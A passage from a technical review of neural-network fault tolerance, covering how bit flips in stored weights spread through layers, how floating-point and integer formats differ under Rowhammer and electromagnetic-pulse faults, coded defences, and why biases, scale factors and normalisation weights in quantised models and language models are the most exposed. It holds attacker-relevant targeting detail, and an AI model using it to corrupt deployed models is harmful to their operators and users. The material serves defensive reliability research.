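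A floating-point weight has no comparable limit. Flipping bit j of the exponent multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j). The top bit of an 8-bit exponent has j = 7, and flipping it from 0 to 1 turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶. Bacellar and colleagues exclude infinities and invalid numbers from their calculation, but rare flips like this one still dominate the expected squared error. The expected squared error is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, because an error of a thousand may be as likely to change the predicted class as an error of 10³⁶.

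A bit flip in a quantised layer's scale factor, often a floating-point number, rescales the whole layer. A random flip seldom hits the scale factor, because a layer has far more weight bits than scale bits, but an attacker who chooses which bits to flip can target it.

The formula also implies that sparsity reduces the scatter. A weight whose input is 0 contributes nothing to the sum, however badly a flip has corrupted it, so if only k of a neuron's n inputs are active, the scatter grows with k instead of n. ReLU helps because it sets many activations to 0. Removing connections has a similar effect if the device no longer stores the deleted weights. The scatter does not depend on a weight's original value, so a weight stored as 0 is as exposed as any other.

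### Slope and saturation

The slope K describes how an activation function affects small errors. For large errors, it matters more whether the function saturates, meaning that its output levels off. A sigmoid's output can never be wrong by more than 1, however large the error in the sum. ReLU passes on a large positive error in full, but a large negative error can only lower its output to 0, so the output is wrong by at most its original value.

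Bacellar and colleagues rank the step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, as the most resilient of the functions they analyse. Under the worst-case bound, it would be the worst choice, because its slope at the threshold is infinite. Both conclusions can be right, depending on the size of the error and how close the neuron's input is to the threshold.

Steep activation functions suppress errors in neurons whose input sums are far from zero and amplify errors in neurons whose sums are near zero. For example, if an error lowers the sum from 1 to 0.5, the output of a sigmoid ten times as steep as usual changes by only 0.007, compared with 0.11 for the ordinary sigmoid. If the sum falls from 0.05 to −0.05, the steep sigmoid's output changes by 0.24 and the ordinary one's by 0.025. Training affects how many neurons have sums near zero, so the shape of the function does not fully determine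 the outcome.

### Depth

Bacellar and colleagues describe the effect of depth with a simple recurrence. Let e_l² be the mean squared error after layer l. Each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by λ² and adds new error ν from flips in its own weights:

e_l² ≈ λ² · e_(l−1)² + ν

Starting from an undamaged input, the squared error after L layers is

e_L² = ν · (1 − λ^(2L)) / (1 − λ²)

As the number of layers L increases, the squared error levels off at ν/(1 − λ²) if λ is below 1, grows linearly as Lν if λ is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if λ is above 1. After six layers, it is about 1.33ν for λ = 0.5, 6ν for λ = 1 and 1,365ν for λ = 2.

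The factor λ describes typical amplification and is usually much smaller than the worst-case factor K · N · w. In the ReLU example with ten neurons and weights of size 0.2, an error can double at each layer in the worst case. If the weights have random signs and the incoming errors are independent, the squares of the ten contributions add up to 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 times the squared error of one neuron. That makes λ about 0.63, so a typical error shrinks at each layer. Adding depth to the same network could therefore dampen errors from random flips but amplify errors from chosen flips.

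An error in layer l passes through L − l further layers, so under the recurrence its square is multiplied by λ^(2(L−l)) by the time it reaches the output. Early faults therefore do more damage when λ is above 1, and late faults do more when λ is below 1.

The recurrence can show how errors accumulate, but it can't predict a particular network's accuracy, because no real network has the same λ and ν in every layer. Layers differ in size, weights and type, and a few weights can matter far more than the rest. *SANAI* (2026), a paper on protecting weights with error-correcting codes, scores each weight of a ResNet-18 by the damage an attack on it would likely cause, and finds that the damage is concentrated in the top 1% of weights.

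### Does extra width help?

Whether a wider network tolerates faults better depends on whether its weights shrink as it widens. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui argue that a network with more neurons can tolerate more failures. Bacellar and colleagues appear to disagree, arguing that neurons with a larger fan-in are less resilient because they sum more errors.

The table below uses the earlier example of three ReLU layers and doubles their width from 10 to 20. The bound is for one fault of size 1 in the first layer. The last column compares the scatter that random flips in quantised weights cause in one neuron. This scatter is proportional to N · w² if the activations keep the same size.

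| Neurons per layer | Largest weight | Worst-case factor per layer | Bound on output error | Scatter from random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 (unchanged) | 4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.14 (divided by √2) | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.1 (halved) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Widening a network reduces both the worst-case error and the random scatter if doubling the number of neurons halves the weights, because each neuron then contributes half as much to the result. If the weights stay the same, widening does harm. If they shrink with the square root of the width, the worst case becomes slightly worse and the random scatter stays constant. Standard random initialisation uses this square-root scaling, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove for a simple linear network that the variance caused by failures then does not fall with width.

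They also show that width protects a network only if its output depends on many neurons rather than a few. Suppose a network outputs the average of 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and each fails with probability 0.001. The output falls by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. If the network instead copies one input and ignores the other 99, the average loss is the same, but the standard deviation is about 0.03.

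This result extends to deep networks if neighbouring neurons compute similar functions and widening the network makes the same internal structure finer. The extension also requires at least about 100 neurons per layer, rare failures and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Digit classifiers trained in the ordinary way did not meet the main condition, because the influence of individual neurons fell too slowly as width increased. A training penalty that made neighbouring neurons similar fixed this but reduced accuracy from 98% to 90%. Adding neurons therefore does not automatically provide the redundancy the theory assumes.

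Bacellar and colleagues also argue that very wide layers have a worse signal-to-noise ratio, but their argument compares a squared quantity with an unsquared one. In their formula, the squared average shift grows as n², where n is the fan-in, while the signal grows as n. The square of the signal also grows as n², so the average shift stays a constant fraction of the signal. For integer weights, that fraction is roughly 2p, where p is the bit error rate, or 0.2% when p is one in a thousand. Their wider networks did lose accuracy faster in tests, but wider networks also receive more bit flips at a fixed bit error rate.

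Shrinking the weights limits the effect of a flip in a quantised layer, but it does not protect a floating-point layer against exponent flips.

A layer's width relative to the other layers also matters. Schorn, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks*, trace each decision back through the network and divide the credit for it among the neurons. The credit in each layer adds up to 1, so the average share in a layer of n neurons is 1/n. They therefore expect errors in narrow layers to be more harmful. El-Mhamdi and colleagues likewise warn that a layer with too few neurons becomes a single point of failure. Both analyses concern faulty activations or neurons, so they do not directly cover bit flips in stored weights.

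### Shortcuts and faults that occur together

The formulas above describe networks where each layer receives input only from the one before it. A ResNet's shortcut (or residual) connections add a layer's input to its output, so an error can bypass the layer unchanged. The worst-case factor becomes 1 + K · N · w, which raises it from 0.5 to 1.5 in the sigmoid example. In the recurrence, λ² becomes 1 + λ² if the errors on the two paths are independent, so the error no longer levels off.

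Schorn and colleagues also expect additive connections to make a network more sensitive to errors. If a small fraction of the values on each of two paths is wrong and the errors are in different places, adding the paths roughly doubles the fraction of wrong values. Bacellar and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that deep networks are at risk when they lack residual connections or careful normalisation, though their recurrence includes neither feature. A shortcut also carries the undamaged signal, so an error may grow in absolute size but not relative to the signal. The formulas alone don't settle whether additive connections make a network more sensitive.

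Averages over independent flips can also be misleading when faults occur together. A magnetic pulse may make the processor skip the instructions for many neurons at once, and a physical disturbance may corrupt neighbouring bits. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that such faults add terms to their equations and can make large shared errors more likely. The worst-case theorem still holds if f_l counts every faulty neuron, but the bound may then be too high to be useful.

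### Predictions that experiments can test

With the other properties of the network held constant, the theories lead to the following predictions.

- At the same bit error rate and weight range, 8-bit and 4-bit networks should suffer similar damage. Floating-point networks should fail at much lower rates, mainly through flips in exponent bits.
- Increasing the largest weight in a quantised layer should make flips throughout that layer more harmful, as in the released VGG-11 with outlier weights.
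- Saturating activation functions should outperform ReLU when faults cause large errors. For small errors, the result should depend on how many neurons are close to their thresholds.
- Widening a quantised network should reduce the scatter from random flips only if its largest weights shrink faster than the square root of the width grows.
- With the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy, a network with one very narrow layer should be more fragile than one with balanced layers.
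- Injecting an equal error into successive layers should show whether a network amplifies or suppresses it. Early layers should be more sensitive in the first case and late layers in the second.
- Making activations sparser should reduce the damage from random weight flips. Setting weights to 0 should not reduce their exposure if the device still stores them.
- Adding residual connections should increase the absolute error that reaches the output. Whether accuracy also falls depends on how much the connections strengthen the correct signal.

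## How does the number format of the weights change the damage?

Integer formats protect a network well against random bit flips and some large disturbances, because a fault can only change an integer weight within a fixed range. They protect much less against flips chosen by an attacker, and using 4, 6 or 8 bits makes no consistent difference to how many flips the attacker needs.

### How each format stores a weight

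Developers usually train networks in FP32, a 32-bit floating-point format. An FP32 number has a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form an integer e from 0 to 255, and 23 mantissa bits m that hold its digits. Its value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

where 1.m is a binary fraction of at least 1 and less than 2. An exponent of 255 stands for infinity or for NaN ("not a number"), which marks an invalid result. FP16, the 16-bit version, has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits and subtracts 15 instead of 127. Its values reach only about 65,500.

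A weight of 0.5 equals 2⁻¹, and FP32 stores its exponent as 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the highest mantissa bit instead raises the weight only from 0.5 to 0.75.

Quantisation replaces each floating-point weight r with an integer code q:

q = round(r / S) + Z

S is the scale factor (Δ in the earlier formulas), and Z, the zero point, is the integer that represents 0. INT8 codes run from −128 to 127 and INT4 codes from −8 to 7. Zhang and colleagues use the symmetric version, in which Z is 0 and the largest value in the layer sets the scale factor. With N bits per weight,

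S = max|r| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

In the 4-bit example, the largest weight in a layer has size 0.7, so S is 0.7/7 = 0.1. A weight of 0.3 becomes 3, stored as 0011, and a weight of −0.3 becomes −3, stored as 1101.

Zhang and colleagues also give the example of an INT8 weight stored as 85, or 01010101 in binary. Flipping its top bit gives 11010101, or −43. If the scale factor S is 0.01, the weight changes from 0.85 to −0.43.

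In a binary network, a flip always reverses the weight's sign. The table below shows the largest change that one flip can make to a weight of 0.5 in a layer whose largest weight is 1. The integer formats first round the weight to the nearest step.

| Format | Bits per weight | Stored value | After the worst flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 0.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 0.5 | 32,768 |
| INT8 | 8 | 0.504 | −0.504 |
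| INT4 | 4 | 0.571 | −0.571 |
| Binary | 1 | +1 | −1 |

### Bit position and direction in floating-point weights

In the 2019 tests by Hong and colleagues, most of the harmful exponent flips were in the exponent's top bit. In LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, they found 28,902 harmful flips in 28,879 parameters, so almost every vulnerable parameter had exactly one harmful bit.

They also tested both directions of flip in five networks, and every harmful flip changed a 0 to a 1. The format explains why. A weight smaller than 2 in magnitude always has a top exponent bit of 0, and only flipping that bit to 1 can raise the magnitude to 2 or more. Most weights have a magnitude between about 0.00003 and 2, and in these the next three exponent bits are already 1. Clearing one of those bits divides the weight by at least 65,000, which is almost the same as deleting it, and networks usually tolerate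 that. Flipping the sign bit also does little harm, since it changes a weight between −1 and 1 by at most 2.

With floating-point weights, the damage depends on whether a fault sets bits to 1 or clears them to 0. Setting bits can turn almost any weight into an enormous value, while clearing them does little damage. Integer weights have no such asymmetry, because setting or clearing the top bit of an INT8 weight changes it by 128 steps.

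Almost every weight has a top exponent bit of 0, yet only about half the parameters in most of these networks were vulnerable. Hong and colleagues attribute this mainly to ReLU, which sets to zero the huge negative sums that corrupted negative weights tend to cause.

### Random flips

Rakin and colleagues reported in 2019 that a floating-point ResNet-18 malfunctioned after a single bit flip in a randomly chosen weight. The 8-bit version, as described earlier, lost less than 1% accuracy after 100 random flips. The tests were not quite equal, because the floating-point test targeted the top of the exponent while the 8-bit flips could land on any bit. But 100 random flips in 8-bit weights hit the top bit of a weight about 12 times on average, so the 8-bit network was still much more robust.

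Later work found floating-point networks less fragile. Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, flipped the top exponent bit of randomly chosen weights in two networks that classify digits, a large VGG network and a small network with about 50,000 weights, and repeated each test 15 times. A single flip caused no measurable loss of accuracy in either network. With 15 flips, the relative accuracy drop averaged 0.13 in the VGG network and 0.37 in the small one, and with 140 flips it averaged 0.61 and 0.75. The spread between runs was often as large as the average, which suggests that the flips ruined the network in some runs and barely affected it in others.

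These results are hard to reconcile with those of Hong and colleagues. If half of all weights were vulnerable to this flip, 15 random flips would almost always include a harmful one. The digit task does not explain the difference, because Hong and colleagues also found about half the parameters vulnerable in small digit classifiers. The claim that one random flip disables a floating-point network is therefore too strong as a general rule, even for flips of the top exponent bit.

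Hong and colleagues also simulated Rowhammer attacks in which the attacker could not control where the flips landed in the memory of the program running the network. They tested a floating-point VGG16 with flip patterns recorded from 12 memory modules, using 25 runs per module. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. The most flip-prone module caused a drop this large in 24 runs. Another did so in only one run, where a single flip removed more than 99.9% of the network's accuracy. Only six of the 300 runs crashed the program. An attacker can therefore ruin a floating-point network without choosing which bits to flip, if the memory produces enough flips.

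*Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, by Ribes, Malek and colleagues, cites two earlier studies that reached the opposite conclusion, finding quantised parameters more sensitive to faults than floating-point ones. The disagreement may partly come from different ways of averaging. In FP32, 23 of the 32 bits are mantissa bits, and flipping one of them changes a weight by at most half its size. An INT8 weight has fewer harmless bits, and flipping one of its bits at random moves it by about 32 steps on average, a quarter of the largest weight in the layer. A typical flip may therefore change an INT8 weight more than an FP32 weight, although the worst flip changes an FP32 weight far more.

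In their own experiments, Ribes and colleagues set more than 87% of the weights to zero, grouped the remaining weights in each layer into at most 128 shared values, and then quantised those values. The compressed networks used as little as 1/86 of their original memory, and random single-bit faults reduced accuracy by up to 13.56%. The network looks up each weight in a table of shared values, so one flip in that table changes every weight that uses the affected entry. The losses therefore can't be attributed to the integer format alone.

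### Chosen flips at 4, 6 and 8 bits

Quantised networks are much more vulnerable when an attacker chooses which bits to flip. Rakin and colleagues attacked four sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 at three precisions, running each combination five times. The number in each network's name is its layer count. The table gives the median number of flips that brought accuracy below 11%.

| Network | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
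|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| ResNet-32 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| ResNet-44 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| ResNet-56 | 18 | 17 | 21 |

In 48 of the 60 runs, the attack needed fewer than 20 bit flips. ResNet-20 was slightly easier to attack at 4 bits than at 8, while the other three networks were slightly harder. Rakin and colleagues saw no clear relation between precision and robustness. Many floating-point versions of these networks can fail after one well-chosen flip, so quantisation raises the attacker's effort, but only to about ten or twenty flips.

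The quantisation formula suggests that the number of bits matters so little because flipping the top bit changes a weight by nearly the same amount in each format. The change is 1.01 times the largest weight in the layer at 8 bits, 1.03 times at 6 bits and 1.14 times at 4 bits.

Attackers mostly flip top bits. In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) ran 7,500 simulated attacks with three search methods. The flipped bits included the top bit in 71.4% of the changes to 4-bit weights and 80.4% of the changes to 8-bit weights.

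Their flip counts confirm that precision has no consistent effect on attacks against overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the standard search needed fewer flips for the 4-bit models than for the 8-bit ones, averaging 15 versus 19 for ResNet-20 and 80 versus 106 for VGG-11. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes, it needed more flips for the 4-bit models, averaging 171 versus 104 for ResNet-18 and 499 versus 428 for VGG-11. Each average comes from up to 100 attacks.

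Precision may matter more to an attacker who wants to change the answer for one image without changing the others. The search designed for this attack needed more flips at 8 bits in all three networks where Velčický and colleagues could compare the formats. The averages rose from 5 to 6, from 11 to 26 and from 31 to 47. Three networks are too few to establish a general rule.

### One magnetic pulse, four formats

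In 2026, Breier and colleagues made the most direct comparison of formats, using faults in a real memory chip. They prepared four image classifiers trained on ImageNet (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11) in FP32, FP16, INT8 and INT4. The conversion itself reduced accuracy only slightly, by at most 1.5 percentage points, in the INT4 ResNet-18.

The 4 MB memory chip was too small for any of the networks in any format, so Breier and colleagues divided each network's weights into segments of up to 4 MB and corrupted one segment at a time with EMFI. They placed each corrupted segment in an otherwise intact copy of its network, producing 352 faulty models, and measured each model's accuracy on 4,096 images.

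Nearly all the floating-point networks fell to about 0.1% accuracy, which is chance for 1,000 classes. The table shows the highest accuracy that Breier and colleagues list for each network after a fault in an early, middle or late segment. They list no figures for the INT4 versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 because accuracy was very low whichever segment they corrupted.

| Network | FP32 | FP16 | INT8 | INT4 |
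|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | near chance | near chance | 6.4% | very low |
| ResNet-34 | near chance | near chance | 53.1% | very low |
| ResNet-50 | near chance | near chance | 49.1% | 22.2% |
| VGG-11 | 0.1% | 62.8% | 68.1% | 65.0% |

The undamaged INT8 VGG-11 scored 68.2%, so in the best case the fault had almost no effect. A fault in the segment containing the first layers reduced every listed network to chance accuracy, even with INT8 weights. The only good FP16 result came from VGG-11's last segment, which held only 1.4 MB.

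Breier and colleagues conclude that INT8 offers the best balance between accuracy and resistance to EMFI. They attribute the difference between floating-point and integer formats to the range of values each can represent. The pulse often set whole bytes to 11111111 or 11111110. Four bytes of 11111111 make an FP32 weight NaN, and four of 11111110 make it about −1.7 × 10³⁸. In one ResNet-18 segment, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the fault and reached about ±3.4 × 10³⁸ afterwards. A NaN is especially harmful because any sum that includes one is also NaN, so a single NaN weight in a kernel can make all of that kernel's outputs NaN.

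The limited range of integers is probably only part of the explanation. In the signed INT8 format that Breier and colleagues describe, 11111111 means −1 and 11111110 means −2. Both are less than 2% of the layer's largest weight in magnitude, so the pulse set the affected weights close to zero instead of pushing them to an extreme. A fault that set bytes to 10000000, or −128, would test INT8 far more severely.

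The same byte patterns distort INT4 weights more than INT8 weights. Each byte holds two 4-bit weights, and the pulse turned them into −1 or −2 on a scale that ends at 7, so the corrupted weights were up to 29% as large as the largest weight. Some of INT8's advantage over INT4 may come from the specific values this pulse produced.

### What the size of the fault does to the comparison

Each full segment held 4 MB, which is about one million FP32 weights, four million INT8 weights or eight million INT4 weights. A fault therefore reached four times as many weights in an INT8 network as in its FP32 version. VGG-11 filled 127 segments in FP32 and 32 in INT8. The FP32 version collapsed when the pulse reached less than 1% of its weights, while the INT8 version could keep its normal accuracy with about 3% exposed. INT8 did better even though each fault reached more of its weights, so the finding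 that this kind of fault harms floating-point weights more is fairly strong.

The comparison between INT8 and INT4 is weaker because an INT4 segment covers twice as much of the network, so lower accuracy could come from a larger fault rather than a more fragile format. ResNet-50, for example, filled seven segments in INT8 and four in INT4.

Comparisons between the networks are even weaker. One segment was about a third of the INT8 ResNet-18 but only a thirty-second of the INT8 VGG-11, so VGG-11's much higher accuracy may simply mean that the pulse damaged a smaller part of it. VGG-11 also accounts for 239 of the 352 faulty models because it is larger and has more segments. Any average over all the models therefore mostly describes VGG-11.

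The fault was also very large. When Breier and colleagues filled the chip with random data, the pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes, or some 600,000. With that many wrong bytes, at least one floating-point weight is almost certain to become NaN or enormous. The experiment therefore can't show how the formats compare when a fault changes only a few bits.

The pattern of corruption stayed nearly the same when the researchers switched the chip off and on and repeated the test over several days. The 352 models therefore show the effect of much the same fault on different groups of weights, not 352 independent faults. Breier and colleagues used one trained copy of each network, so they could not measure variation between training runs.

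The networks ran on a separate desktop computer with a graphics processor, and only the weights passed through the disturbed chip. This setup isolates the effect of corrupted storage, which suits a comparison of number formats, but it omits processor and program faults that a pulse might cause on a complete embedded device.

### Binary weights

Binary weights have no exponent or high-order bits, but each flip still reverses the sign of a full-sized weight. In 2019, Hong and colleagues found that 623 parameters (1%) of a binarised LeNet-5 were vulnerable to a single flip, while the INT8 version had none. Of the 623, 420 were in the final classification layer. Another 150 were in the first convolutional layer, which the method does not binarise, so a network described as binary can still contain a few vulnerable values in a wider format.

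Tests with radiation, which can flip bits by accident, gave mixed results. Breier and colleagues report that Libano and colleagues tested two versions of a small network for classifying digits on an FPGA. The binary version produced 39% fewer erroneous outputs than the 32-bit floating-point version, but the share of its errors that changed the predicted class was about 12% higher. If both figures are relative to the floating-point network, the binary one still misclassified about a third less often, since 0.61 × 1.12 is about 0.68.

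The binary network's higher share of serious errors is consistent with its number format. Many flips in a floating-point weight hit the mantissa and change the output too little to alter the predicted class, but a binary weight has no such minor bits. However, radiation on an FPGA can also corrupt the configuration memory, which defines the circuit. A binary network needs a smaller circuit and less weight storage, so it has fewer bits that radiation can hit, which may account for some of the 39% reduction.

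*Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a binary network on an FPGA was inherently resilient to faults in the configuration memory and the circuit's registers. Those tests did not target stored weights, so they are weak evidence about the effect of number format.

Binary networks can still lose much of their accuracy. Ribes and colleagues describe an experiment by Khoshavi and colleagues in which 100 single-bit faults in the last fully connected layers of a binary network reduced accuracy by 76.7%.

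Evidence on chosen flips is more favourable but hard to interpret. Velčický and colleagues cite a claim that RA-BNN, a binary network designed as a defence, increases resistance to the standard bit-flip search 125-fold. Developers have to train it from scratch, and it is four times as large as the unprotected network. The extra size may account for part of the gain.

### Changing the codes for the integers

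An integer weight can jump from 5 to −3 with one flip because the standard codes for these values, 0101 and 1101, differ in a single bit. Velčický and colleagues keep the same integers but give them longer codes that differ in more places. In their shortest code for 4-bit weights, 5 becomes 0101110 and −3 becomes 1010001, so an attacker has to flip all seven bits to turn one into the other. Only 16 of the 128 possible seven-bit strings represent a weight, and any two of those 16 differ in at least three bits, so one or two flips in a weight always leave an invalid string that the device can detect.

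The weights do not change, so the network keeps its accuracy and needs no retraining. Velčický and colleagues report that attacks needed up to 7.6 times as many flips for 4-bit networks and 12.4 times as many for 8-bit networks. The increase was smaller against the standard search for destroying accuracy, ranging from 3.7 to 6.7 times for 4-bit networks with the shortest code. About a fifth of the weight changes made by that search already involved more than one flipped bit, so the longer codes added fewer flips to those changes.

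Velčický and colleagues derived these figures from attacks on the unprotected networks. They recorded how each weight changed and counted the flips that the same changes would need with the new codes. An attacker who knows the codes could choose changes that need fewer flips. For example, changing a weight from 5 to −3 takes seven flips, but changing it from 5 to −4 takes only three and disturbs the weight slightly more. Against such an attacker, the shortest code may therefore multiply the number of flips needed by about three instead of seven.

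How well the eight-bit code for 4-bit weights limits the damage also depends on the fault model. The code stores −8, the most extreme weight, as 11111111. A pulse that sets every bit in a byte to 1, as the one in the 2026 experiment often did, would therefore change the weight to −8 without producing an invalid string. In ordinary INT4 storage, the same byte would hold two weights of −1.

The codes for 4-bit weights have seven, eight or nine bits, which adds 75%, 100% or 125% to weight storage. The codes for 8-bit weights have 12, 13 or 14 bits, which adds between 50% and 75%. A protected 4-bit network therefore needs about as much weight storage as an unprotected 8-bit one, which cancels most of the saving from using 4-bit weights.

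Decoding also adds time. On a desktop processor, decoding all the weights of a 4-bit ResNet-20 took 0.31 milliseconds and classifying an input took 0.83 milliseconds, so decoding before every input adds about 37% to the classification time. Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding only once per 1,000 inputs, because a Rowhammer attack needs several seconds to flip enough bits. This requires storing a decoded copy of the weights, and many microcontrollers lack the memory for one. They would have to decode the weights as they used them, which would delay every input.

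## Which parameters does quantisation leave exposed?

The most exposed parameters in a quantised network are the few that its designers store with more bits than the rest. An 8-bit image classifier usually stores its biases as 32-bit integers, and an 8-bit language model usually stores its normalisation weights as floating-point numbers. These high-precision tensors (arrays of numbers) take up little memory, but a random bit flip in one of them tends to do far more damage than one in the quantised weights.

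### Why biases stay 32 bits wide

*Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes the arithmetic that Google adopted in TensorFlow Lite, its software for running networks on phones and small devices. The processor multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adds the products to a running total, the accumulator. One product can exceed 16,000 and a neuron may sum thousands of them, so the accumulator needs 32 bits. *A2Q* (2023) explains that a total too large for a narrower accumulator wraps around to the other end of the range, which can reduce accuracy.

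The bias is added to this total, so it must use the same unit, which is the weights' scale factor multiplied by the activations' scale factor. If these factors are 0.01 and 0.02, the unit is 0.0002 and a bias of 0.5 becomes the integer 2,500, which does not fit into 8 bits. A coarser scale would make it fit, but Jacob and colleagues point out that any rounding error in a bias shifts many outputs in the same direction. Biases make up so few of the parameters that storing them with more bits takes little extra memory. After adding the bias, the processor rescales the total and clips it to the 8-bit range of the next layer's inputs.

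Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers the successor to TensorFlow Lite, still prescribes 32-bit integer biases. PyTorch instead stores the biases of quantised layers as 32-bit floating-point numbers, according to the forum thread *Bias in MobileNet V2 int8 model*, though one of its two back ends converts them to 32-bit integers when the network runs. A bias stored in floating point has exponent bits, which carry the same dangers described earlier for weights.

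### What one flip does to a sum

If activations run from 0 to 127, flipping any one of the top 18 bits of a 32-bit integer bias changes the accumulator total by more than any single-bit flip in an 8-bit weight can. Flipping the weight's top bit changes the weight by 128 steps, which alters a product by at most 128 × 127 = 16,256 accumulator units. Flipping bit k of the bias, counting from 0, changes the total by 2^k units, which exceeds 16,256 from bit 14 (2^14 = 16,384) upwards. Some networks shift the zero point so that activations span 255 steps. The worst weight flip then changes a product by 32,640 units, and flipping any one of the top 17 bias bits has a larger effect.

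A bit flip in a bias adds the same amount for every input, whereas a flip in a weight has no effect when the activation it multiplies is 0. In a convolutional layer, the faulty bias adds that amount to every output in its channel, the grid of values that one kernel produces. A faulty kernel weight also acts on the whole channel, but its effect varies with the activation at each position.

Clipping limits the damage. Flipping bit 30 changes the total by about a billion units, but once a flip has pushed a channel to the end of its 8-bit range, flipping a higher bit can't push it further.

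Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, found this pattern in a U-Net, a convolutional network they used to label each pixel of a driving scene with a class such as road, sky or vegetation. They flipped single bits in an integer version with 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases. Weight flips changed hardly any labels except in the first layer. Bias flips caused significant errors on average above bit 16, very few below bit 13 and none below bit 9. The calculated crossover at bit 14 falls within this transition. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues themselves attribute the transition to the size of the biases, which need no more than about 17 bits in most of the influential layers.

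The effect of a bit flip also depends on the sign of the bias. A small positive integer has zeros in its high bits, so flipping one of them (other than the sign bit) makes the bias much larger. A small negative integer has ones there, so the same flip makes the bias much more negative. ReLU then sets the channel's output to zero, which usually does less harm than forcing it to its maximum.

The U-Net's last layer has no ReLU and one bias for each of six classes. A high-bit flip in a positive bias makes the network assign that bias's class to every pixel, while one in a negative bias makes it assign the class to none. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues predicted from the frequency of each class that such flips would mislabel 37.1% of pixels on average, and measured 37.6%. In the middle of the U-Net, however, even flipping a bias's sign bit changed no labels, because the weights there are close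 to zero.

### Bias flips against weight flips in six networks

Abumandour and colleagues compared weights and biases in six convolutional networks. ResNet-8, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 classify CIFAR-10 images, MobileNetV1 detects whether a picture contains a person, and DS-CNN recognises spoken commands. In each trial, the researchers flipped one random bit in a chosen tensor and measured the squared change in the class scores. They averaged the results over 200 trials per tensor. The average for the median bias tensor was between 65 and 12,000 times that for the median weight tensor, depending on the network. Squaring magnifies these ratios, whose square roots are about 8 and 110.

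To measure how far a fault spreads, they define activation change coverage as the fraction of a network's intermediate activations that change by more than a threshold, here 10%. If aᵢ is one of N activations before the fault and aᵢ′ the same activation afterwards, then

coverage = (number of i for which |aᵢ′ − aᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + ε) > 0.1) / N

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In ResNet-18, the median coverage was 0.54 for a flip in a high-precision tensor and 0.01 for a flip in a quantised one. The median accuracy drops were 75 points and 0 points.

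In high-precision tensors, flips that spread further tended to do more damage in every network except DS-CNN, where nearly all such flips were so harmful that the damage varied little. In quantised weights, few flips were damaging, and those were not reliably the ones that spread furthest. An attacker therefore has to search for harmful weight bits but does not need to search the biases.

Abumandour and colleagues tested this by flipping random bits only in the high-precision tensors. This attack is more targeted than flipping random bits anywhere in the network, but less targeted than choosing each bit. Each of the six networks fell to chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs. ResNet-50 was the hardest to damage, with a median of 14 flips in successful runs. On ResNet-8, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and DS-CNN, successful runs took a median of two to four flips, whereas the standard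 search for chosen flips needed 6 to 19. Searches that consider only weights can therefore overestimate how many flips it takes to ruin a quantised network.

These figures are based on the assumption that every selected bit flips. With physical Rowhammer faults on a desktop computer, the median attack left four of five convolutional networks at roughly chance accuracy and the fifth, ResNet-50, at 21.6%.

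### Normalisation weights in language models

Language models rescale their activations between the large matrix multiplications. A common method is RMSNorm, which *MIVE* (2026) gives as

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean of all xⱼ² + ε)

The normalisation weight γᵢ multiplies channel i for every input, so a stored fault in it affects them all. Developers keep normalisation weights in a wide format for accuracy and numerical stability. For example, Abumandour and colleagues note that the official quantised files of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 store them in FP32. The exponent bits of these weights therefore remain exposed, however few bits the other weights have.

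Abumandour and colleagues attacked four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Up to 64 random bit flips in the normalisation tensors and the biases of the attention layers reduced each model to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. The same number of flips spread over all parameters did so in at most 12.5% of runs, because nearly all of them landed in the 8-bit weights, which hold over 99.96% of the parameter bits.

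High-precision tensors can't explain all of those 12.5%, since 64 random flips would hit them in fewer than 3% of runs. Scale factors may explain some of the rest, because a flip in one rescales many weights. Language-model formats also often store a separate scale for each short block of weights, which gives random flips more scales to hit. Bacellar and colleagues observe that a flip in a shared zero point shifts all the weights that use it by the same amount. Abumandour and colleagues did not report separate results for scale factors, so this explanation is untested.

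*SBFA* (2025), a study of single-flip attacks on language models, also considers it more realistic to attack both the 8-bit weights and the remaining floating-point tensors than to attack the 8-bit weights alone. By contrast, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found normalisation to be the least vulnerable component of the language models it tested, but it injected transient errors into the graphics processor's calculations, not lasting faults into stored weights.

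### Why some small networks are more exposed

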